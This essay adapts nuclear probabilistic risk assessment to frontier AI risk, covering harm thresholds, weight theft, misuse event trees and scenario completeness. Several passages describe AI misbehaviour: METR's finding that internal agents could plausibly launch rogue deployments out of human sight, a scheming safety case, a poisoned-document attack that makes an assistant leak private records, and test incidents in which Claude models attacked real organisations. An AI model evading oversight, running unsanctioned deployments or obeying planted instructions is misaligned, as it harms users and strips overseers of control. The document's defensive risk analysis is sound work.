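Legislators have set thresholds based on casualties and financial damage. Jackson and colleagues summarise the threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, as risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act has much the same threshold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes it as death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

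The words "single incident" matter because they exclude harm that reaches the threshold only in total. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate frauds costing $5 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. A court would have to decide whether 1,000 attacks by one group in one campaign are one incident or 1,000, and an analyst has to choose an answer before counting incidents.

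Company documents can be less specific than the laws. The DeepMind safety case is a structured argument that a model isn't capable enough at scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, to cause severe harm. The outside reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" in it, so they wrote their own, drawing on the RAISE Act and a British government scale: more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. An attack that killed 70 people and injured nobody else would meet the RAISE Act's threshold but not the reviewers'. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the safety case covered only the model's weights or also everything built around them.

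Analysts can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting an exceedance curve, which is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with damage measured in dollars. Analysts of AI-assisted cyberattacks already estimate losses in dollars. A reader concerned with $10 million losses and one concerned with $1 billion losses can use the same curve.

But most of the data will be about small losses. Suppose records show one loss above $10 million a year. If losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, a loss above $1 billion, the law's threshold, occurs once in 100 years. If they are 30 times as rare, it occurs once in 900 years. A few years of records might fit either assumption, leaving a ninefold difference in the estimated frequency.

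PRA for AI, by Wisakanto and colleagues, divides harm severity into six bands instead of using a curve. The lowest band starts at one death or $10 million in losses, and the highest starts at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. On average, each step up multiplies the minimum number of deaths by about 55. Bands this wide are realistic given how little anyone knows, but a safeguard could halve the expected deaths without moving a scenario to a lower band.

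The scale also implies an exchange rate between lives and money. Its lowest level equates one death with $10 million, and its highest equates 500 million deaths with $400 trillion, or $800,000 per death. The Californian threshold implies $20 million per death. No rate is the correct one, but two analysts using different scales could rank the same two risks in opposite orders.

Some harms don't convert into either unit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale with separate descriptions for ten kinds of harm, including lost privacy, unequal treatment and damage to democratic norms. Its lowest level covers financial losses under $10,000, while the lowest level in PRA for AI starts at $10 million. The survey's scale can therefore register an ordinary fraud or a biased hiring tool. Someone analyzing catastrophes can reasonably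 leave both out, as long as readers know that "no harm" on the PRA for AI scale could include a $9 million loss.

Every model needs some account of final harm, because that is what people want to prevent. But final harm does not work as a substitute for core damage, because it occurs outside the developer's systems, when it is too late to prevent, and is hard to count even then. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held said that sources give widely different damage estimates for the same kinds of incident. It is also often unclear how much of an incident to attribute to AI.

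### Stolen weights and successful misuse

Theft of model weights looks much more like core damage. An analyst can define it as the moment someone without permission holds a copy complete enough to run. It happens at the developer's boundary, before any harm to the public, and like core damage it could lead to several different harms.

Theft of model weights differs from core damage in two ways. First, reactor operators would notice core damage within hours or days, but a thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so a developer that has recorded no thefts may have missed one. Second, whether theft leads to public harm depends on who the thief is and what other models are available. A copy of the world's most capable model could be very dangerous in the hands of a group planning an attack. Two years later, the same copy might add nothing to what anyone can download for free.

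A successful misuse attempt is harder to define. Success could mean that the model answered, that the answer was correct, or that the attacker managed to use it. Suppose 100 people get an answer to a dangerous question, 40 answers are correct, and two people have the skill to act on what they learned. A developer could report 100, 40 or two successes. The first figure is the easiest to get from transcripts, but the last is the most closely linked to harm.

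Even with a fixed definition, "misuse" can range from a phishing email to help with a pathogen. If an analyst put both under one end state, almost all of the total would be phishing. Each type of misuse needs its own count, with a stated task that the attacker has to complete.

### Rogue deployments

For loss of control, the best-developed candidate is a "rogue deployment", which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The report is a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and make it robust against security and monitoring.

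METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially in the following months.

The grading resembles the nuclear distinction between core damage and a large early release. A small rogue deployment that staff can find and shut down is like a damaged core inside an intact containment. A highly robust rogue deployment is closer to a release, because the people responsible can no longer easily stop what follows. Both would occur in or close to the developer's systems, normally before any public harm.

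The definition needs to be more precise before analysts can use it to count events. Read literally, it includes an agent that an engineer started and forgot about over a weekend. It also sets no minimum size or duration. The finding in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concerns a "minimal" rogue deployment, which suggests a very low threshold. An analyst might count only deployments in which the agents obtained computing power nobody had assigned to them or kept running after someone tried to stop them.

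METR's finding also doesn't include a frequency. "Plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity" is a judgement about whether an event could happen, and it would be the same whether the expected rate was one a month or one in 50 years. By definition, humans don't know about at least some of these deployments, so a count of the known ones is only a minimum.

Readers also cannot use the report to compare companies. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons, let participants redact information about themselves, and allowed any company to withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Even so, METR had more access and editorial independence than in its earlier work with these companies. All four would have to accept stricter terms before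 anyone could publish a rate for each company.

### Why a capability threshold is not an end state

Most developers' safety frameworks are built around capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. These thresholds are attractive as end states because a developer's own staff can test for them before release and get the result well before any harm occurs.

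But a capability exists before an accident sequence starts, rather than resulting from it. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also requires someone to use them and a vulnerable target. In the earlier example of 1,000 hostile attempts a year, removing the safeguards raised successes from one to 1,000, but the model would have crossed the same capability thresholds with or without them.

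The nuclear equivalent is the amount of radioactive material in the core. White lists "inventory surrogates" as one of four kinds of surrogate that regulators could use for new reactors. A small inventory can limit the worst possible release, but an engineer can't tell from it how often a release will happen. A capability test can set a similar limit. If a model really can't help with a pathogen, the analyst can drop that branch from the tree, whoever is using the model.

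The reassurance ends once the model passes the test, because the developer then knows that harm is possible but has no estimate of how often it would occur. Jackson and colleagues add that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. More precise wording would make the threshold easier to apply, but the threshold would still describe the model rather than an event.

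| Candidate | Clear definition? | Can the developer see it? | Before public harm? | Link to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Engineers can estimate it |
| 50 deaths or $1 billion | Mostly | Rarely | No | None needed |
| Stolen weights | Yes | Not always | Yes | Depends on the thief and the alternatives |
| Successful misuse attempt | Only for a stated task | In part | Usually | Depends on the task and the attacker |
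| Rogue deployment | Partly | Not always | Usually | Nobody has an established estimate |
| Capability threshold | Often vague | Yes, by testing | Yes | A source of risk, not an outcome |

### An uncertainty of a factor of 1,000

The last column is the weakest part of the table. Suppose a developer shows that an intermediate outcome, such as the theft of model weights, will happen at most once in 100 years. Expert estimates of the chance that such a theft ends in catastrophe range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

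| Chance that the outcome leads to catastrophe | Catastrophes, if the outcome occurs once in 100 years | Limit on the outcome that keeps catastrophes to one in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | One in a million years | Once in 100 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 | One in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |

The developer has met its limit in every row, but the risk of catastrophe differs by a factor of 1,000 between the first row and the last. That difference would remain even if the developer knew the theft rate exactly.

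NRC staff made conservative assumptions because they were uncertain about their own link. Doing the same here means using the bottom row, which allows one theft in 100,000 years. No developer could demonstrate a rate that low, and if the true link were 1 in 10,000, the limit would be 1,000 times stricter than necessary.

Taking the middle of the range doesn't solve the problem either. If every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely, the median is about 1 in 316, but the mean is about 1 in 69, because the highest values contribute most of it. Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses mean values for the first comparison with its guidelines. Using the median here would understate the expected number of catastrophes by a factor of more than four.

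The surrogate is more useful for comparisons. If a new security measure halves the number of thefts, it also halves the number of catastrophes that follow from them, however likely a theft is to lead to a catastrophe. This holds only if the measure stops dangerous and harmless thieves equally often.

That condition may easily fail for misuse. Suppose ten attempts to get dangerous help from a model succeed. Nine come from amateurs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and one comes from an expert group with a 1 in 10 chance. A new classifier then stops all nine amateurs but misses the experts. The number of successful attempts falls by 90%, so a developer that set its targets by that number would record a large improvement, even though the expected number of catastrophes falls by less than 1%.

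Moving the end state closer to the final harm makes the link between them less uncertain, since a working weapon predicts deaths much better than an answer in a chat window does. But the analyst then has to estimate how often answers lead to weapons as part of the end state's frequency instead of as part of the link, and that estimate is as uncertain as before. Moving the end state reduces the overall uncertainty only if someone can observe and count the later event.

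### The case for several end states

It is better to count the amateurs and the experts separately. Each group then has its own frequency and its own link, and the range for each link can be much narrower than a single range covering both groups. The same applies to thefts by criminals and by states, and to small and robust rogue deployments.

Nuclear practice offers a precedent, since NRC staff apply the core damage and release guidelines together. Researchers who study loss of control have also started to grade outcomes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, sorts 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and duration. The mildest grade, "deviation", covers small harms that people can contain fairly easily. A middle grade covers very damaging events that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent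 and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Anthropic similarly divides its analysis of misalignment into eight pathways.

Separate counts also show trade-offs that a single number would hide. Suppose a developer gives 50 more engineers access to its most sensitive systems to watch its agents more closely. Rogue deployments fall from 0.10 to 0.04 a year, but thefts of weights rise from 0.01 to 0.02, because more people could leak them. The combined count falls from 0.11 to 0.06. But if a theft is 100 times as likely as a rogue deployment to end in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe has almost doubled. With separate counts, a reviewer can see the rise in thefts and ask about it, even without knowing the right weighting.

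Adding the counts is also risky because they can overlap. Rogue agents might copy the model's weights to an outside computer, and that one sequence would then reach two end states. Reactor analysts have a similar overlap, because a large early release normally follows core damage. They report both frequencies without adding them.

A longer list gives a developer more chances to publicise whichever number looks best. The remedy is to fix the list and definitions before the assessment starts and to report every count, including those that got worse.

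Each end state would also need its own limit, depending on what could still stop the harm afterwards. The developer can still ban the account and warn the authorities after a misuse attempt succeeds on a hosted model, but it can do much less once the model's weights are stolen. The NRC applies the same reasoning when it sets a stricter core damage guideline for an open containment. By that reasoning, the limit for stolen weights would be much lower than the limit for a single harmful answer.

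## Whether a list of scenarios can cover open-ended use

Analysts calculate the total frequency of reaching an end state by adding up the frequencies of the scenarios on a list, wherever they set the end state. Completeness is the degree to which that list contains all the risk that matters. Within one event tree, the branch frequencies must add up to the frequency of the initiating event, but there is no known total against which to check the list of initiating events.

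The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats completeness as one of three kinds of uncertainty in a PRA, along with input values and the choice of model. Its draft guidance gives, as examples of gaps, phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that analysts know about but have no agreed method for handling. AI risk models can have both kinds of gap. For example, analysts know that control over a company's coding agents can erode gradually, but they have no agreed method for modelling it.

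### How nuclear analysts search

Reactor analysts combine several searches, since each can find events that another misses.

To build a master logic diagram, the analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top, such as an overheated core, and asks what would have to be true for it to happen. Either the core produces too much heat or the plant removes too little. The plant removes too little if coolant escapes, stops flowing or cannot pass its heat on. The analyst keeps breaking down each cause until reaching specific events, such as a pipe break or a failed pump.

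A failure modes and effects analysis works from the bottom up. The analyst goes through the plant's systems one at a time, asks how each could fail, and notes which failures would trip the reactor. This method is good at finding awkward cases, such as an electrical panel whose loss both trips the reactor and disables a safety pump.

The analyst then compares the results with operating experience and with lists from similar plants. Analysts and reviewers can use the database in the IAEA's 1993 guide, which has about 300 initiating-event records from about 30 plant studies. If the lists for most of the similar plants include the loss of compressed air for instruments and a new study doesn't, the analyst has to explain why. Comparison can't reveal an event that all the earlier studies missed.

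In another IAEA procedure, analysts screen hazards, select initiating events, and identify end states and safety measures before they group anything. The groups depend on the safety measures, so analysts need to know those first.

Screening removes events too rare or too mild to matter. In a comment on NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of WASH-1400, an engineer who had used similar diagrams recalled setting a frequency below which no further work was needed, and wrote that this "can save a lot of money". But small omissions add up. An analyst who drops 200 sequences that each occur once in 100 million years underestimates the total frequency by two per million years, which is a fifth of a core damage frequency of ten per million years.

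### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

In 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts to review WASH-1400. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that event trees and fault trees can never be complete in a mathematical sense. The reviewers cared instead about whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They called an omission significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

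They disagreed about whether WASH-1400 had significant omissions. In the three years since its publication, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled the risk. The industry also had several hundred reactor-years of relevant experience, so early signs of any large unlisted sequences might have started to appear. The only possible sign was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk from all sequences, known and unknown, was well below the limit set by experience.

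A rough calculation shows why von Hippel's doubt matters. If reactors run for a total of 300 years without a core melt, an analyst can rule out a rate above about one per 100 reactor-years with 95% confidence. WASH-1400 put the rate at about one per 20,000 reactor-years. Experience alone supported only the first figure, so the 200-fold lower estimate depended on the analysis, including the completeness of its list.

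Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They could not tell whether its core melt estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that its error bands were too narrow. They still judged the method sound and recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use it more widely. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's results were too optimistic by a factor of less than four, if at all, and were probably pessimistic. The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary.

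The reviewers also said that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect WASH-1400's finding that transients, small losses of coolant and human error were important contributors to risk. Six months later, all three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open after a transient, coolant drained out through it, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

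WASH-1400 had identified this kind of accident, and the accident helped revive interest in PRA. But it is weak evidence that the list was complete, because a list covering only half the risk would still have had a 50% chance of including the first serious accident, compared with 90% for a list covering 90% of the risk. The accident is better evidence that a correct list does little good if nobody acts on it.

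### Searching from the AI system outwards

AI analysts have no equivalent of a reactor's heat balance to organise a top-down search, and much less operating experience. Wisakanto and colleagues replace the heat balance with a taxonomy of the AI system's characteristics, which they call aspects. It has four main categories:

- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as planning or writing code.
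- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about risky subjects, such as biology or computer security.
- **Affordances** are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act, including access that nobody intended.
- **Impact domains** are where harm could occur, such as people's health, institutions or ecosystems.

The taxonomy has five levels, from these categories down to individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to give broad coverage. The hazards at the bottom are only examples, and assessors have to add others that suit the system. An assessment then goes as follows:

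1. The assessors choose how deep to go. A shallow assessment covers broad groups of aspects, while a deeper one takes individual aspects and may examine how pairs of them interact.
2. They pick an aspect and imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system, with everything else unchanged. They ask what new harms this would make possible, both from the system doing something well and from its mistakes.
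3. They trace a pathway from the aspect to each harm, working forward from the system and backward from the harm.
4. They estimate the severity and likelihood of each scenario in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions.
5. A workbook converts each pair of bands into a risk level and reports the highest level found in each group of aspects.

One of the paper's examples starts from a capability called autonomous data management. Suppose a company's AI assistant can add outside documents to the store of information it uses to answer questions. The assessor works forward from this capability by asking what an attacker could do with it. An attacker could plant a document containing hidden instructions, which the assistant adds to the store. Weeks later, the assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question and follows the instructions, sending private records to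 the attacker. The pathway ends in the impact domain of privacy and security.

The assessor works backward from the leaked records and asks what else could make the assistant send them out. It might confuse two customers with the same name, which requires no attacker. The assessor can also pair the capability with an affordance, such as sending messages. If the assistant can't send messages, the planted document can still corrupt its answers but can't make it send out the records.

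The method would probably miss harms that need three or more aspects at once. A taxonomy with 40 aspects has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using known and imagined threats to choose larger combinations rather than going through them all. They also warn that assessors may fixate on the examples they are given, and that no current method, including theirs, can fully deal with unknown unknowns. The project's page on PRA for AI describes mapping every pathway as impractical. The method also has no objective stopping point, so assessors decide when they have sampled an aspect enough and write down why.

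The final report card uses the highest value among the scenarios, so it doesn't give the total risk either. If ten separate scenarios each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing similar harm this year, the highest value is one in 1,000, but the chance that at least one occurs is about one in 100. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that milder scenarios don't dilute the worst one. Adding the values could count the planted document three times, because the categories deliberately overlap and it could appear under data management, security knowledge and privacy.

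### Searching from the attacker inwards

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, divides a risk area by who might misuse a model to attack (the actor), whom they attack (the target) and how (the vector). For cyberattacks, it takes the actors from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. The targets come from government lists of critical infrastructure, and the vectors from a study of real attempts to use AI in attacks.

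These lists give 560 combinations, too many to model separately. The researchers first narrow them down using historical data and plausibility, but keep a few novel cases for variety. They then choose scenarios that reflect how AI could make an attacker more skilled, let the attacker do more in the same time, or make a new kind of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the choices, and the researchers build a separate risk model for each scenario they keep.

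For example, a hobbyist could in principle attack a hospital, a bank or a defence contractor, using stolen passwords, malicious software or a flood of traffic. An analyst might keep the scenario in which the hobbyist uses malicious software against a hospital, because AI could write code that the hobbyist can't. Murray and colleagues give hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets as an example of an unrealistic combination, so the analyst would drop the attack on a well-guarded defence contractor.

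That decision is sensible for a world without AI, but AI could make it wrong. Suppose 10,000 hobbyists each try such an attack once a year and one attempt in a million succeeds. We would then expect one success every 100 years. If AI raises the success rate to one in 10,000, we would expect one every year. The novelty check is supposed to catch cases like this, but it depends on someone imagining them. An analyst could reduce the problem by pruning twice, once assuming attackers have today's skills and once assuming they have the skills AI might give them.

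The method would also miss harms without an attacker, such as when the AI assistant confuses two customers. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control too, though that would need different categories from the cyber ones. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. PRA for AI can at least represent these, because its pathways can include small harms that accumulate.

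The 2026 incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during tests would have been hard to find with either search method. The actor-target-vector split starts from a hostile person, and these incidents had none. PRA for AI would have directed assessors to the models' hacking capability and to unintended access, but the prompt said there was no internet connection. To find the scenario, an assessor would have had to check whether that was true.

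Murray and colleagues see the main weakness of PRA for AI as a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". Their own method gives a shorter list that is easier to quantify but leaves out more. They say the method is designed to map all possible scenarios, but they accept that analysts cannot model them all, and they don't estimate how much of the risk the selected scenarios account for.

Using both methods could give a rough estimate of that share. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's scenarios. If it also found two-thirds of all scenarios, there are 60 in total, and ten are on neither list. This assumes that the teams searched independently. Teams that had read the same incident reports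 would overlap more and underestimate what they had missed. The estimate also ignores how much risk each scenario carries, and one of the missing ten could carry more than the other 59 combined.

### A total with no upper limit

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts, where the concern was raised that many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds on risk. The models cover selected scenarios, and nobody has an objective test for when the selection is sufficient. Jackson and colleagues consider such models useful for finding the main pathways and comparing safeguards, but less suitable for setting risk thresholds or showing that a system is safe.

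The reason is a short formula:

True total = listed total ÷ share of the risk that is on the list

Suppose the listed scenarios add up to one catastrophe in 1,000 years, and a regulator accepts at most one in 200 years.

| Share of the risk on the list | True total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | One in 1,000 years | Yes |
| 50% | One in 500 years | Yes |
| 10% | One in 100 years | No |
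| 1% | One in 10 years | No |

If the share of the risk that the listed scenarios cover is unknown, it could be close to zero, so their total puts no upper bound on the risk. More precise estimates for those scenarios would not change this. The total is more useful to a regulator when it exceeds the risk limit, because the system then fails regardless of what the list omits.

The total of the listed scenarios is a lower bound on the risk only if its estimates aren't too high. If experts overestimated every listed scenario fivefold and the list covered half the risk, the true total would be 40% of the listed one. Lewis and colleagues faced this problem with WASH-1400, where some assumptions raised the estimate, others lowered it, and they could not tell which had the larger effect.

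Using a list of scenarios to compare safeguards is safer than using it to certify a system, but an incomplete list still favours safeguards designed for the scenarios on it. Suppose the true risk is 100 catastrophes in 10,000 years, and the list covers ten of them. Safeguard A is a filter built for the listed scenarios. It prevents six of the listed catastrophes and none of the others. Safeguard B is a general restriction on what the model can access. It prevents three of the listed catastrophes and 45 of the 90 unlisted ones. A comparison based on the list would rate A twice as effective as B, even though B prevents 48 catastrophes in total and A prevents six.

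Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions. They point out that two models can give very different estimates of total damage and still rank the same safeguard first. That agreement is reassuring if the models' scenarios come from different searches, but models that use the same list will rank the same safeguard first anyway.

### Dividing the possibilities exhaustively

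One way to deal with missing scenarios is to start with categories that together cover every case. For example, in any harmful incident involving AI, either somebody intended the harm or nobody did, so every scenario fits one of these two categories, including those nobody has thought of.

Dividing scenarios into intended and unintended covers every case, but it doesn't show how much risk each category contains. The unintended category could include a hundred scenarios that the analyst never lists. The master logic diagram has the same weakness in principle, but it is much less serious for a reactor because the core can overheat only if it produces heat faster than the heat is removed. Engineers can measure both rates and protect against causes they haven't identified.

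Something similar is possible for a few AI end states. To steal a model's weights over a network, a thief has to move a large file out of the developer's systems. If the file is 1,000 gigabytes and the developer physically limits outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes at least 100 days, even if the thief uses a method that no one has listed. The developer would still have to deal separately with theft of the physical drives and with smaller, compressed copies of the weights.

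Misuse has no such bottleneck. An attacker gets all of a hosted model's help through its outputs, but a dangerous answer can be as short as a harmless one, and the attacker can assemble it from several innocent-looking replies. Dividing scenarios exhaustively is therefore more useful for theft than for the open-ended uses that make AI hard to model.

### Adding a remainder and learning from incidents

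Another answer is to add a term for everything not on the list, as Anthropic does in its analysis of misalignment:

Total = listed scenarios + remainder

Leaving out the term for unlisted scenarios amounts to setting it to zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Including an estimate gives reviewers a number to challenge, though it may be little more than a guess. If the listed scenarios contribute one catastrophe per 10,000 years and the unlisted ones could contribute between one and 100, the total is between two and 101 per 10,000 years, and most of that range comes from the term with the least analysis behind it.

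Incidents can help a developer estimate how much its list of scenarios misses. If the developer fixes its list in January and six of the 20 incidents it records that year match nothing on the list, a reasonable first estimate is that about 30% of incidents fall outside it. This estimate applies to the kind of incident the developer can observe, most of which will be minor. A much larger share of catastrophes might come from unlisted scenarios.

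NRC guidance treats completeness similarly, and includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the ways to address it. For AI, participants in the workshop generally favoured updating risk models when the evidence changes, rather than only on fixed dates. Jackson and colleagues give examples of triggers, including a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of an important assumption. They also suggest recording the evidence behind each assumption, so that analysts can see which assumptions a new incident undermines. But near misses, which would be the best warning of a missing scenario, are poorly documented.

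A long enough record without a catastrophe would put an upper limit on the rate of catastrophes from all scenarios, listed or not, but that limit falls slowly as the record grows. With no catastrophes in *n* model-years, an analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n* a year. Ten model-years without one rule out only rates above 0.3 a year, and supporting a limit of one in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 model-years. Developers could reach that figure sooner by pooling the records of many models, but they would have to assume that the newest model is no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

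## Misuse scenarios written as event trees

Several papers model AI misuse in something close to event-tree form. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much AI could raise the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that affect one another's probabilities, to judge whether AI has pushed a cyber risk past an acceptable limit.

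Nobody can add these results together or rank them, because they count different things.

| | SaferAI's cyber models | Righetti's biological model | Jackson and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a sequence | An attempted attack | An attempt to make a virus | No single event |
| What lies inside the boundary | All attackers of one skill level using one method on one type of target | People acting alone or in groups of up to five | Attackers, AI tools, email defences and employees |
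| End state | Economic damage | An epidemic, then deaths | A risk level, such as "intolerable" |
| Unit of the result | Dollars per year | Chance of an epidemic per year, and deaths per year | A probability with no time unit |
| Developer's safeguards | Assumed not to work | No new ones assumed | Can be variables in the network |

### From attempts to dollars

Murray and colleagues divide the SaferAI method into six steps:

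1. Choose the scenarios, using the split into actors, targets and vectors.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose a measurable sign of AI capability for each factor, such as a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
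5. Ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the yearly damage.

The four factors multiply together:

Damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × damage per success

In a misuse scenario, the branch points of the event tree are the steps of the attack, each with a probability of success. The number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes per year gives the frequency of initiating events. As an invented example, suppose 50 groups each attack small firms ten times a year. The attack has four steps, each of which works half the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $200,000. The groups make 500 attempts a year, about 31 succeed, and the damage is $6.25 million a year.

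An attempt has to be defined the same way when counting attempts and when estimating their probability of success. A single phishing campaign can reach thousands of people, so some steps happen once per campaign and others once per target. In one scenario, Murray and colleagues set the probability of the campaign-wide steps to 100% and model the rest for a single target. If a group runs ten campaigns a year, each reaching 1,000 people, and one target in 1,000 falls victim, the group averages ten successes a year. An analyst who multiplied the ten campaigns by the one-in-1,000 figure would expect one success in a century.

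The researchers take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. They include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. In the model, each step either succeeds or fails, and an attack causes damage only if every step succeeds, so the model leaves out the cost of failed attacks. In the invented example, if each of the 469 failures cost the target $5,000 to clean up, the true damage would be more than a third higher than the modelled damage.

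The end state was a problem in a scenario about criminals who steal and sell passwords, because their work finishes when the passwords go on sale but most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses them. The researchers modelled the theft in detail and the later ransomware attack only roughly. They suggest chaining separate risk models in future, and an analyst could do the same for stolen model weights. An analyst who chained the models and also added up their totals would count the same losses twice.

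### Estimating the help from AI

The baseline comes from incident reports, security companies' data and case studies, mostly from the two or three years before the study. Success rates for individual steps are especially hard to find because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. To test these reviews, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and could not detect errors that the researchers and the reviewer shared.

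The cyber team used two benchmarks for the AI estimates. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to estimate each factor for attackers with an AI model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder.

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms by a moderately capable criminal group. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their estimates, with help from superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), and revised them.

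This was too slow and expensive to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. They also sometimes predicted less help from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though by definition it could also solve the easier ones.

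Murray and colleagues leave the developer's safeguards out of the calculation. They assume that attackers can use all of a model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying open weights. They suggest adding the probability of such access later as another factor. That factor should multiply only the damage that AI adds. Suppose AI would raise yearly damage from $6.25 million to $13 million, but only one attacker in ten can get access. The total is then about $6.9 million. Multiplying the whole $13 million by 10% would give $1.3 million, which wrongly assumes that the safeguards also stop attackers who never used AI.

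In the last step, a Monte Carlo simulation many times over draws a value for every factor from an expert's range and multiplies the values. The result is a distribution of possible values for the average yearly damage instead of a single figure. Because it covers only uncertainty about the average, it doesn't show how bad an unusually bad year could be.

### Results for the nine scenarios

The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. One was the best available in October 2025, when AI could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The other was that of a hypothetical model that could solve even the hardest tasks.

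Estimated damage with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. The estimates rose significantly again at the higher capability level. The team found no consistent pattern of AI helping unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the researchers also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, they calculated the average as:

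Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million, with limits of $0.5 million and $10 million, which gives an average of about $2.4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but lowers the upper limit to $2 million, the average falls by more than half, to about $1.1 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI made those attackers less dangerous.

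The main driver among the four factors differed between scenarios, but it was never attempts per actor. The researchers divided AI's effect among the factors using Shapley values on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. For example, if AI doubled the number of actors and quadrupled the chance of success, the chance of success would get two-thirds of the credit, because quadrupling is two doublings. Among the attack steps, AI helped most with gaining access, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though this varied a lot between scenarios.

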